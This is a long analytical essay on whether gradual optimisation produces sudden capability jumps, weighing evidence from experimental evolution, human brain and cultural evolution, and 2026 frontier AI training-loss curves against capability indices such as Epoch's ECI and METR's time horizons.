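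The record contains both patterns and many mixtures of the two. According to *Approaches to Macroevolution*, sustained change in one direction is the least common pattern. *Environmental drivers of body size evolution in crocodile-line archosaurs*, for instance, finds that body size in the ancestors and relatives of crocodiles evolved mostly in short bursts, although some gradual change may have contributed. *Evolution and extinction can occur rapidly* cites an estimate that about 22% of the DNA differences between species arose in bursts as species formed, and the rest accumulated gradually.

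Change that looks sudden in the fossil record can be very slow from one generation to the next. According to *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces*, "rapid" speciation may extend over a few hundred thousand years. Suppose a species doubles in size over 200,000 years, with five years to a generation. The doubling takes 40,000 generations, more than Lenski's bacteria took to start using citrate. Average growth is less than 0.002% per generation. If the species then stays the same size for five million years, the doubling takes up about 4% of its history and may fall within a single layer of rock.

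Punctuated equilibrium is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's claim, even where the fossils are clear. Nobody can check that selection stayed constant, and a burst of evolution may be due to a change in climate or a move to a new habitat. Most of the measurements are also of body size and form rather than what the animals could do.

### Genome, trait and fitness

The experiments show more exactly than fossils can what jumped and what set the timing:

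| Case | Change in the genome | Change in the trait | Change in fitness | What set the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrate use | Successive mutations, including a short duplication | Barely detectable at first, then large | 1% to 2% at the first step, much more after refinement | Earlier mutations and competition from other useful ones |
| EQU in Avida | Usually one mutation at the last step | Absent, then complete | A large jump, of a size the researchers set | The build-up of simpler functions, and chance |
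| RNA shapes | One mutation at each change of shape | Small or large | Often a jump, sometimes none | Drift to a suitable sequence |

None of these cases required a sudden, large change in the genome. This supports Yudkowsky's premise that gradual changes to a design can produce sudden changes in its results, but it also means that the size of a genetic change is a poor guide to its importance. The timing was equally hard to predict from outside. About half of the Avida populations never evolved EQU, although all of them had identical conditions, and eleven of Lenski's twelve populations still can't live on citrate.

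Intervening directly gave more warning than watching the curves. Leon and colleagues switched on CitT in revived bacteria and found that the first step had become clearly advantageous by generation 29,000. That is 2,500 generations, or about a year, before the earliest known citrate user. A laboratory that had already guessed which gene to switch on could have run this test at the time and learned that the population was ready.

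## The human case: was selection steady, and what jumped?

Evidence about human evolution comes from skulls, stone tools, genomes and comparisons with living apes. It is much weaker than evidence from an experiment that keeps a population in a constant medium and freezes a sample every 500 generations, but it is good enough to test each premise of Yudkowsky's argument separately.

### Whether selection kept the same target

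Christiano made the main objection to the premise of steady selection. According to the wiki page *Changing selection pressures argument*, he first published it in 2018, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo named it in 2020. Ngo quotes it at length in his essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

Christiano argues that a chimpanzee's success depends very little on making technology, doing science or accumulating knowledge, so selection was hardly acting on those abilities. Simple changes to a chimpanzee's brain might have made it much better at them, but selection would not have favoured those changes because they brought the individual little benefit. When our ancestors' way of life changed so that these abilities became useful, selection began to act on them and they improved quickly.

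On this account, evolution selected mainly for traits other than intelligence until the target changed, so the sudden jump did not come from steady selection for intelligence. Fitness could have risen smoothly throughout, as in the earlier example of the two brain sizes. Christiano adds that evolution can't select for skills on the basis that they will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain almost nothing from passing on knowledge, although their group may gain a great deal.

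He concludes that usefulness should improve more smoothly in AI than it did among apes, because developers select for useful systems all along.

Yudkowsky replied in his 2021 exchange with Christiano that the design that evolution found matters more than what it was selecting for. Brains shaped by selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear power plants. He concluded that a fairly small genetic change must have added a very wide range of abilities at once, and that AI developers might find a similar design. Christiano can accept that such designs exist, but the two disagree about whether people who search for usefulness from the start would find weaker versions first.

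### Why useful culture did not evolve sooner

Ngo asked why no other species has evolved much culture if culture is so valuable and simple changes would have been enough to produce it. He considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

| Explanation | Ngo's estimate | What it suggests about jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced culture is of little use to a species with weaker general and social skills | 40% | The value of culture rises steeply once those skills improve |
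| Selection does not directly favour it in such species | 45% | The jump came from a change of target |
| It is too complex for such species to evolve | 15% | Progress can speed up once the prerequisites exist |

Only the second explanation clearly supports Christiano. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and listeners may be deceived or give nothing in return. But chimpanzees have evolved some other forms of cooperation despite the same difficulties, perhaps starting among relatives. Ngo still rated this explanation highest, because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection. Nobody has tried such selection, and he called his estimates very rough.

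He also doubted that developers would be as thorough as Christiano expects. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* set out their limitations. If an important idea goes unnoticed while computing power grows, it may produce a larger jump when someone finally tries it. Developers may also have to train on what they can measure and hope that other abilities follow, as they did with GPT-3. The abilities they care about would then be by-products of the optimisation, as technology was for evolution. Christiano agrees that this happens within individual training runs, but he doesn't think it happens across the field, because researchers compare results and pursue what works. Ngo found the argument plausible but "far from fully convincing".

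### From 90% to 95%

Ngo supported his first explanation with an example that draws on work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland. Suppose one person invents a skill and teaches it to a second, who teaches it to a third, and so on. If each learner has a probability p of copying it correctly, the average number of people in the chain, including the inventor, is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p)

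| Chance of copying correctly | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of people in the chain | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

Raising the chance from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length of the chain, because it halves the error rate. With 25 years between teacher and pupil, the skill would last for about 500 years instead of 250, giving people twice as long to improve it.

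The effect is sharper if each person teaches more than one other. Suppose each person with the skill teaches an average of 1.1 people. At 90% accuracy, each produces an average of 0.99 new experts, so the skill eventually dies out, after an average of 100 people have known it. At 95%, each produces 1.045, and the skill can spread and last indefinitely. The threshold is about 91%, so a small improvement in learning can determine whether a skill survives.

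This shows a threshold for one skill, and skills differ in difficulty. As a group copies more accurately, it might keep simple knots first, then baskets and then boats, so its total number of skills could grow smoothly even though each has its own threshold. The total can still rise steeply if the skills build on one another. For example, a group that can't reliably pass on cord-making will also lose nets, snares and bows.

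### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2013

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, dropped the assumption that selection on hominid brains had been constant. He pointed out that humans, compared with scorpions, compete far more through their brains than through their armour. He considered it almost certain that a growing share of selection had acted on the brain.

If selection on the brain became much stronger, the gap between chimpanzees and humans may have taken correspondingly more optimisation to produce. Yudkowsky accepted this and said the gap could then reflect ordinary, proportional returns on selection.

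He denied that even very strong selection could have redesigned the brain from scratch. In a population of N individuals, a new mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and takes roughly

2 ln(N) / s

generations to do so. If N is 10,000 and s is 1%, that is about 1,840 generations, or 46,000 years. If each mutation is useful only once the one before it has spread, five million years has room for about 109 of them in a row. With an advantage of 0.1%, there is room for only 11. Many independent mutations can spread at the same time, and one can begin to spread before the last has finished, so these are rough figures. But they help to explain why the human brain still has the same general plan as a chimpanzee's.

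His remaining claim was that the returns on better brains had not fallen sharply. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%, and extra thinking had little value, selection would have favoured a smaller brain that used less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so improvements in how they worked must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists describe the same effect in lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light.

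He also argued that if each advance had been much harder than the last, other species should have nearly caught up, and chimpanzees might by now have a simple language. This argument is less persuasive, because several human species with large brains were alive until a few tens of thousands of years ago. Our species may have no close rivals now only because it outlasted or displaced the others.

The change in what selection favoured doesn't entirely refute the 2008 claim. If hominids' own tools and social lives made intelligence more valuable, the acceleration came from within the evolving system. In Saxe's networks, the weights likewise began to change faster although the learning rate was fixed. But if a changing climate altered what selection favoured, the acceleration had an external cause that was not steady.

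### Brain size in the fossil record

Average brain volume in the human line rose from around 350 millilitres to a peak of 1,499 over about seven million years, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. Researchers agree that it increased overall but disagree about how the increase was spread over time.

In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls. They allowed for differences in body size, and repeated each analysis with 1,000 different datasets and trees to account for uncertainty about the fossils' ages and the hominid family tree. Brains grew gradually within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. Püschel and colleagues concluded that this counts against a single constant pressure towards larger brains, and thought it fitted a feedback between brain size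 and social life, culture, technology or language.

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found a more uneven history. He combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils, without adjusting for body size, and identified two periods of growth, from about 2 million to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Brain size changed little in the 1.2 million years before the first period or in the 800,000 years between the two. The boundaries are uncertain by several hundred thousand years.

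His rates also show that the long-term trend was far from a steady increase. Brain size grew by about 13.3 standard deviations over 127,600 generations. He estimated that the average typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, in either direction. If every change had been an increase, the whole enlargement would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or about 2,200 years, so most of the changes must have cancelled out.

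This supports Yudkowsky's view that size alone can't explain the human mind. He argued that if enlarging an early hominid's brain had been enough to produce a human one, human brains would have evolved much sooner, because organs can change size quickly. Another possibility is that a larger brain would have helped all along but used too much energy. We can't tell from the fossils which explanation is right.

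*Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* describes a gradual trend in brain size interrupted by large steps about 1.9 million and 100,000 years ago. It links the earlier step, an 80% expansion, to a period when large lakes repeatedly filled and dried up in East Africa. If that is correct, a change in the environment helped cause the fastest growth.

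Even if this step took only 100,000 years, brains grew by an average of 0.015% per generation. The fossil record therefore supports gradual change in the brain much better than it supports steady selection.

### Neurons and genes

Brain volume is a crude measure of architecture because species differ in how densely they pack their neurons. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei. Her paper *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012) concludes that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the number expected for a primate brain of that size. Later work from the same group, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, found that humans fit every primate scaling rule reported so far. The human brain stands out for having more neurons than any other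 primate's.

The widely quoted figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than it seems. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it is the average of four male brains. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second study used the same method on five elderly women and gave an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Neither sex nor age clearly explains the difference.

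Neuron counts for the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. *Are Oligodendrocytes the Culprits or Victims in Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, in a brain three times the size, but the reliability of that ratio depends on the counts used to calculate it.

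The number of neurons in the front of the brain, which people often associate with planning, doesn't seem unusual either. *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (Neuroscience News, 2016) reports that Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and others found no relative expansion there.

These results fit the premise that human brain architecture is a modest extension of what came before, but they don't show that extra neurons caused the difference in ability. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* describes the evidence for such an effect as ambiguous even in primates, the best-studied group. Brain size can also be a poor guide to ability. *Homo floresiensis* was a small human species that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that it made sophisticated tools with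 a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, about the size of a great ape's. Its abilities must have depended more on wiring or learning than on volume.

Some small genetic changes may have had large effects. *ARHGAP11B*, a gene found only in the human line, began as a partial copy of another gene roughly five million years ago. A later change to a single DNA letter altered the gene's protein, which now increases the number of cells that go on to produce neurons. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex in the fetal marmoset* (2020), Heide, Haffner and colleagues inserted the gene into marmosets, which are small monkeys, and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. The researchers ended the experiment before birth, so it did not test whether the gene affects intelligence.

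*The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes a more gradual genetic cause. DUF1220 is a short stretch of protein-coding DNA that occurs many times in the genome, and primates with larger brains tend to have more copies. The paper presents this as a hypothesis. Many other things changed along the same branches of the family tree, so the correlation can't establish the cause.

Claims that a single gene was decisive have a poor record. In 2002 researchers reported signs of recent strong selection on *FOXP2*, a gene involved in speech, and the gene became a popular explanation for language. Atkinson and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis with a larger and more varied set of human genomes and found no evidence of recent selection. Nobody has identified a genetic change that could have supplied the last component needed for a sudden jump in human capability.

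### Children and apes

Even if human brains changed gradually, the jump might have occurred in what one person can think, or it might have come from what people can learn from one another.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following a gaze.

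| Type of test | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social | 74% | 36% | 33% |

If human intelligence were just more of every ability apes have, the children should have done better on both the physical and the social tests. Their advantage was almost entirely on the social ones, which suggests that humans are specialised for learning from others. Critics have objected that the comparison was unfair because the experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children were also very young. Human adults would easily beat chimpanzees on the physical tests, but they would also have had years of instruction.

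Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested whether groups could build on earlier solutions. They used a puzzle box with three stages that had to be solved in order, each giving a better reward than the last. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children who did best had received more instruction and help from others and had copied more.

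These experiments show a large difference in social learning, but they don't cleanly separate individual intelligence from culture. Social learning depends on the brain, and a mind built to learn from others is part of what makes culture possible.

### When tools became complex

Yudkowsky cited a sudden improvement in human artefacts tens of thousands of years ago as evidence for a threshold. Archaeologists once described a revolution in behaviour at about that time, based mainly on evidence from Europe. McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that the supposed signs of this revolution, including blades, bone tools and long-distance exchange, had appeared much earlier in Africa, at different places and times. The change looked sudden in Europe partly because people already had these skills when they arrived there.

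In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the distinct procedures needed to make each kind of stone tool. Until 1.8 million years ago, the tools took two to four procedures. Over the next 1.2 million years the maximum rose to seven, and after about 600,000 years ago it reached 18. Only tools from this last period were clearly more complex than what apes or untrained people could produce without accumulated knowledge.

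| Years ago | Brain size, according to Gingerich | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2 million | Little change | Simple stone flakes |
| 2 to 1.5 million | Growth | First hand axes |
| 1.5 million to 700,000 | Little change | Hand axes remain common |
| 700,000 to 10,000 | Growth | Much more complex tools, then art and boats |
| The last 10,000 | Slight decrease | Farming, writing and industry |

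The maximum number of procedures rose by three in the 2.7 million years before the change and by 11 in the 600,000 years after it. At the earlier rate, a rise of 11 would have taken about ten million years. That counts as a jump by AI Impacts' measure, but 600,000 years spans about 24,000 generations. New finds could also easily change the maximum for any period.

The last row is harder to reconcile with a jump in individual minds. People gained most of their power over the world while their brains were, if anything, shrinking. Yudkowsky mentioned a claim that genes had changed up to a hundred times faster after farming began, but he thought much of that change involved diet and skin colour. An infant born 20,000 years ago would probably have coped well in a modern school.

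### The accumulation of culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mainly to accumulated culture and much less to individual reasoning. His examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a local fern, without fully following the preparation that makes it safe. They grew weaker as they ate it. They had human brains but lacked knowledge that the local Yandruwandha people had inherited.

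In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich modelled how such knowledge builds up. Each generation of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. On the whole they do worse than their model, by an amount that depends on α, but their results vary, with a spread β, and a lucky few do better. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If the result is positive, skill accumulates, and if it is negative, skill decays. In a population of 1,000, average skill falls by about half of β per generation when α is eight times β, and rises by about half of β when α is seven times β. Reducing the copying loss by an eighth is therefore enough to turn steady decline into steady growth. A larger population can have the same effect, because when α is eight times β, skill accumulates only in populations above about 1,670.

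Strictly, the model produces a trend break, but after a few hundred generations the difference in skill is enormous. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost bone tools and other technology after rising seas cut them off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Critics have questioned both the losses and his explanation for them. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) found the archaeological and ethnographic support for such models weak.

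Henrich also offers an answer to Ngo's question about other species. A brain that specialises in learning from others needs extra energy, and it is an advantage only if there is plenty worth learning. But a large stock of knowledge can't build up until brains are good at learning it. Most species have not got past this obstacle. Henrich suggests that our ancestors did because they lived on the ground in larger groups, where the young had more people to copy. After that, culture and genes could each drive changes in the other. Cooking, for example, gives more energy from the same food, and Herculano-Houzel has argued that this allowed human ancestors to support more neurons than other apes.

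Yudkowsky had considered the cultural explanation in 2013, because it threatens his broader conclusion. If most of the gap came from acquiring the ability to accumulate knowledge, and a species can acquire it only once, an even better brain might not bring another gain as large. He replied that culture and individual ability depend on each other. He argued that chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubted that humans had exhausted the benefits of sharing knowledge, since people can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another, as computers might be able to.

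### Pope's argument about learning and death

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope used the cultural explanation to argue against comparing the human case with AI. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad gain in an AI's abilities that its developers' safety methods fail to keep up with.

Pope begins by comparing how fast brains learn with how fast genes evolve. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes over 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution takes a single step that changes the species' genes very little. But nearly all that an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once people could teach their children, some of this learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, he calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

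The numbers are only illustrative, because they treat one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, and because most of what people learn is what their parents already knew. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise ratio. Brains could have improved smoothly for millions of years with little visible result, until culture began to preserve what they learned.

Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, and the model keeps what it learns. They don't delete the result of billions of learning steps and keep only a slight adjustment to the next model's design. Each new model usually starts from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the last, so reusing the earlier work would add comparatively little. He concludes that the human case is no evidence of a coming jump in AI. He accepts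 that AI could still advance very fast by other means, such as AIs doing AI research, but thinks people should judge those directly.

One reply is that human culture had precursors. Chimpanzees learn from one another to crack nuts and fish for termites, and these habits differ between communities. Something must have made human culture accumulate when theirs did not, which again raises the question of whether a small change in the brain was responsible. Pope can accept such a change, because he holds that the brain's own abilities still improved gradually.

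A second reply is that AI may have a similar bottleneck. A language model typically keeps the same weights from one conversation to the next, so most of what it works out for one user is not available to others. If developers found a reliable way to retain such discoveries and share them among all copies of a model, knowledge that now disappears could start to accumulate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also objected in 2023 that the other routes to rapid progress Pope allows could have much the same effect.

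Pope's account doesn't fully support either side of the older debate. It supports Yudkowsky's claim that gradual changes in the brain can lead to a jump in effective intelligence, but it attributes most of the jump to human learning, a second and much faster optimiser whose results had previously been lost. Natural selection may have continued at its usual pace, but the total optimisation acting on human abilities had increased enormously.

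### What one case can support

The premise that the brain changed gradually holds up well. Selection may have been steady in the weak sense that the total pressure on the species stayed within the same limits, but nobody has measured this. Selection on the brain itself almost certainly varied. Human effective intelligence rose far above its earlier trend, but the rise was slow relative to a single lifetime and came largely from accumulated knowledge. Nobody knows how much of the rise would remain without culture, because a person raised without it could not be expected to develop normally.

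The human case therefore shows that a small change in design can have very large consequences when it lets other processes build on one another. It is not a clean example of constant pressure on the brain producing a jump. The citrate-eating bacteria are better evidence that constant pressure can produce a jump, although they gained a much less impressive ability.

Yudkowsky also chose the human case because of its outcome, so it is a poor guide to how common such jumps are. Christiano put a limit on how much it should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that intelligence is inherently prone to jumps. The gap between chimpanzees and humans supports this view only to the extent that the gap would be surprising if the view were false. If a change of target had a 50% chance of producing the same gap without an inherent tendency to jump, the evidence can at most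 double the odds, which raises the probability from 30% to 46%. If that chance was only 10%, the odds could rise as much as tenfold, which would raise the probability to 81%.

The evidence has a further bias that more fossils could not remove. Yudkowsky noted that planets where intelligence never evolves have nobody to notice its absence. Any species that asks how it became intelligent will therefore find that intelligence has evolved at least once, whether the necessary steps were likely or extremely unlikely.

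## Frontier AI models: training loss against measured capability

Frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, are far better documented than early humans. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the training losses of their models since GPT-3.5 and Claude 1, and outside groups have tested the abilities of many of these models. Comparing the two sets of results shows whether loss and ability moved together. Whether a sudden change supports Yudkowsky's claim also depends on how steady the companies' efforts were.

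Developers train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

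### Two published loss curves

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the losses of the company's models on its own code and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, they consider this code their best test because it has never been public, so a model can't do well by having memorised it.

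*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet, 2026) gives 0.902 for o3, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If these are losses per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4, barely changed with o3, and reached 47% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

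In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The two lines meet, so the rate of decline changed but the fitted loss did not jump.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's curve. 机器之心 reports these values from it:

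| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
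| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Whether this curve steepens sharply in 2026, as 机器之心 describes, depends on which models one counts. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.017 a year between Mythos Preview and Opus 5.5. If the last point is the unreleased model instead of Opus 5.5, the later rate is about 0.043 a year. Either way, the change is much smaller than OpenAI's.

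Anthropic's lower loss numbers don't mean that its models predict text better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The units can also change within one company. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. If tokens became 10% longer and the model predicted the text as well as before, the loss per token would rise by about 10%, so a change like this could hide real progress.

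### Why OpenAI's curve bent

The break in OpenAI's loss is probably not good evidence that steady optimisation can have a sudden effect, because OpenAI's effort probably wasn't constant. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and solved the problem around March 2026, which let it apply two years of accumulated research and previously unusable computing power all at once. gw was not certain of this but considered it the leading explanation.

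This would also explain the flat stretch before the break. Mowshowitz observed that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly a quarter of the rate since February 2026. If OpenAI has mainly been catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly. A rate that stayed near 0.156 a year for several years would be evidence against gw's account.

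The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact. One of his objections was that recent models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared the losses of 19 models with public weights on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. The losses were closely correlated, which weakens the objection, although OpenAI's models might behave differently. Mowshowitz doubted that the shape was an artefact but noted that OpenAI had tested on only a small amount of text.

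The choice of horizontal axis also matters. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation, which would account for any burst of spending.

Computation is also an incomplete measure of what goes into a model. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and often much less. Kaplan credits most of the recent gains to better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the sources of progress by training small models with each year's best public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave the same improvement as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and better model designs the same as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two effects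 multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. Patel and Han warned that data quality may matter less for large models, and that better designs also made larger-scale training possible.

### How the ability scores work

Ability is harder to put on one scale than loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into a single score. It assumes that a model's result on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

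result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI estimates models' capabilities from their benchmark scores, using a method from educational testing that allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If the slope is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, one 10 points higher scores 73%, and one 20 points higher scores 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. The method can compare models that never took the same tests, provided that other models link the tests together.

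The index corrects for one source of apparent jumps. Even when C rises at a constant rate, the score on a single benchmark follows an S-curve, so it can rise sharply without a change in the index's slope.

But the scale rests on the assumption that equal steps represent equal increases in capability. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares it with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not represent the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Nobody knows whether a rise from 130 to 140 on the index equals one from 170 to 180, and a different scale could make a trend break smaller or remove it.

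Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview evaluations, the AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines METR's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to models to find each model's horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, though it may not work for two hours itself.

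The trend in METR's time horizons is known more precisely than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would leave the doubling time unchanged if it multiplied every horizon by the same amount. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would alter the doubling time.

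### Equal loss, unequal ability

机器之心 reports the following pairs of loss and AECI scores from Anthropic's charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models had the same loss to three decimal places, yet the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan's explanation is that reinforcement learning improved the other models after pretraining in a way that loss can't measure.

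Measured capability can jump when training loss barely changes, and it can stay roughly on trend when loss falls sharply. From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002 and the capability score rose by 22 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4, loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by 27 points. According to 机器之心, Cotra and Denain also found that capability gains did not accelerate nearly as much as the fall in loss did in 2026.

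Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in capability is not explained by lower loss. Among models with the same loss, later ones scored higher, by 6.9 ECI points a year, compared with 13.3 a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half the progress (between 35% and 75%, with 95% confidence) therefore came from something other than better prediction. As an extreme example of how poorly loss can measure capability, Ivanov described a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could be extremely capable.

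Some abilities may still appear at particular levels of loss. Pachocki reported that models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI's loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and reach 0.68 in four. Pachocki names his measure in advance, as Christiano had asked Yudkowsky to do, but "transformative" is vague enough that people could dispute whether the forecast came true. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded to the graph by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

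### The trend breaks of 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the main acceleration to April 2024. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose almost twice as fast in the two years after that date as in the two years before. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and get much of their skill from reinforcement learning.

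Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early results and testing how well it predicted later ones. On ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast, so the fit contains both a jump and a trend break. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the jump is less certain than the acceleration.

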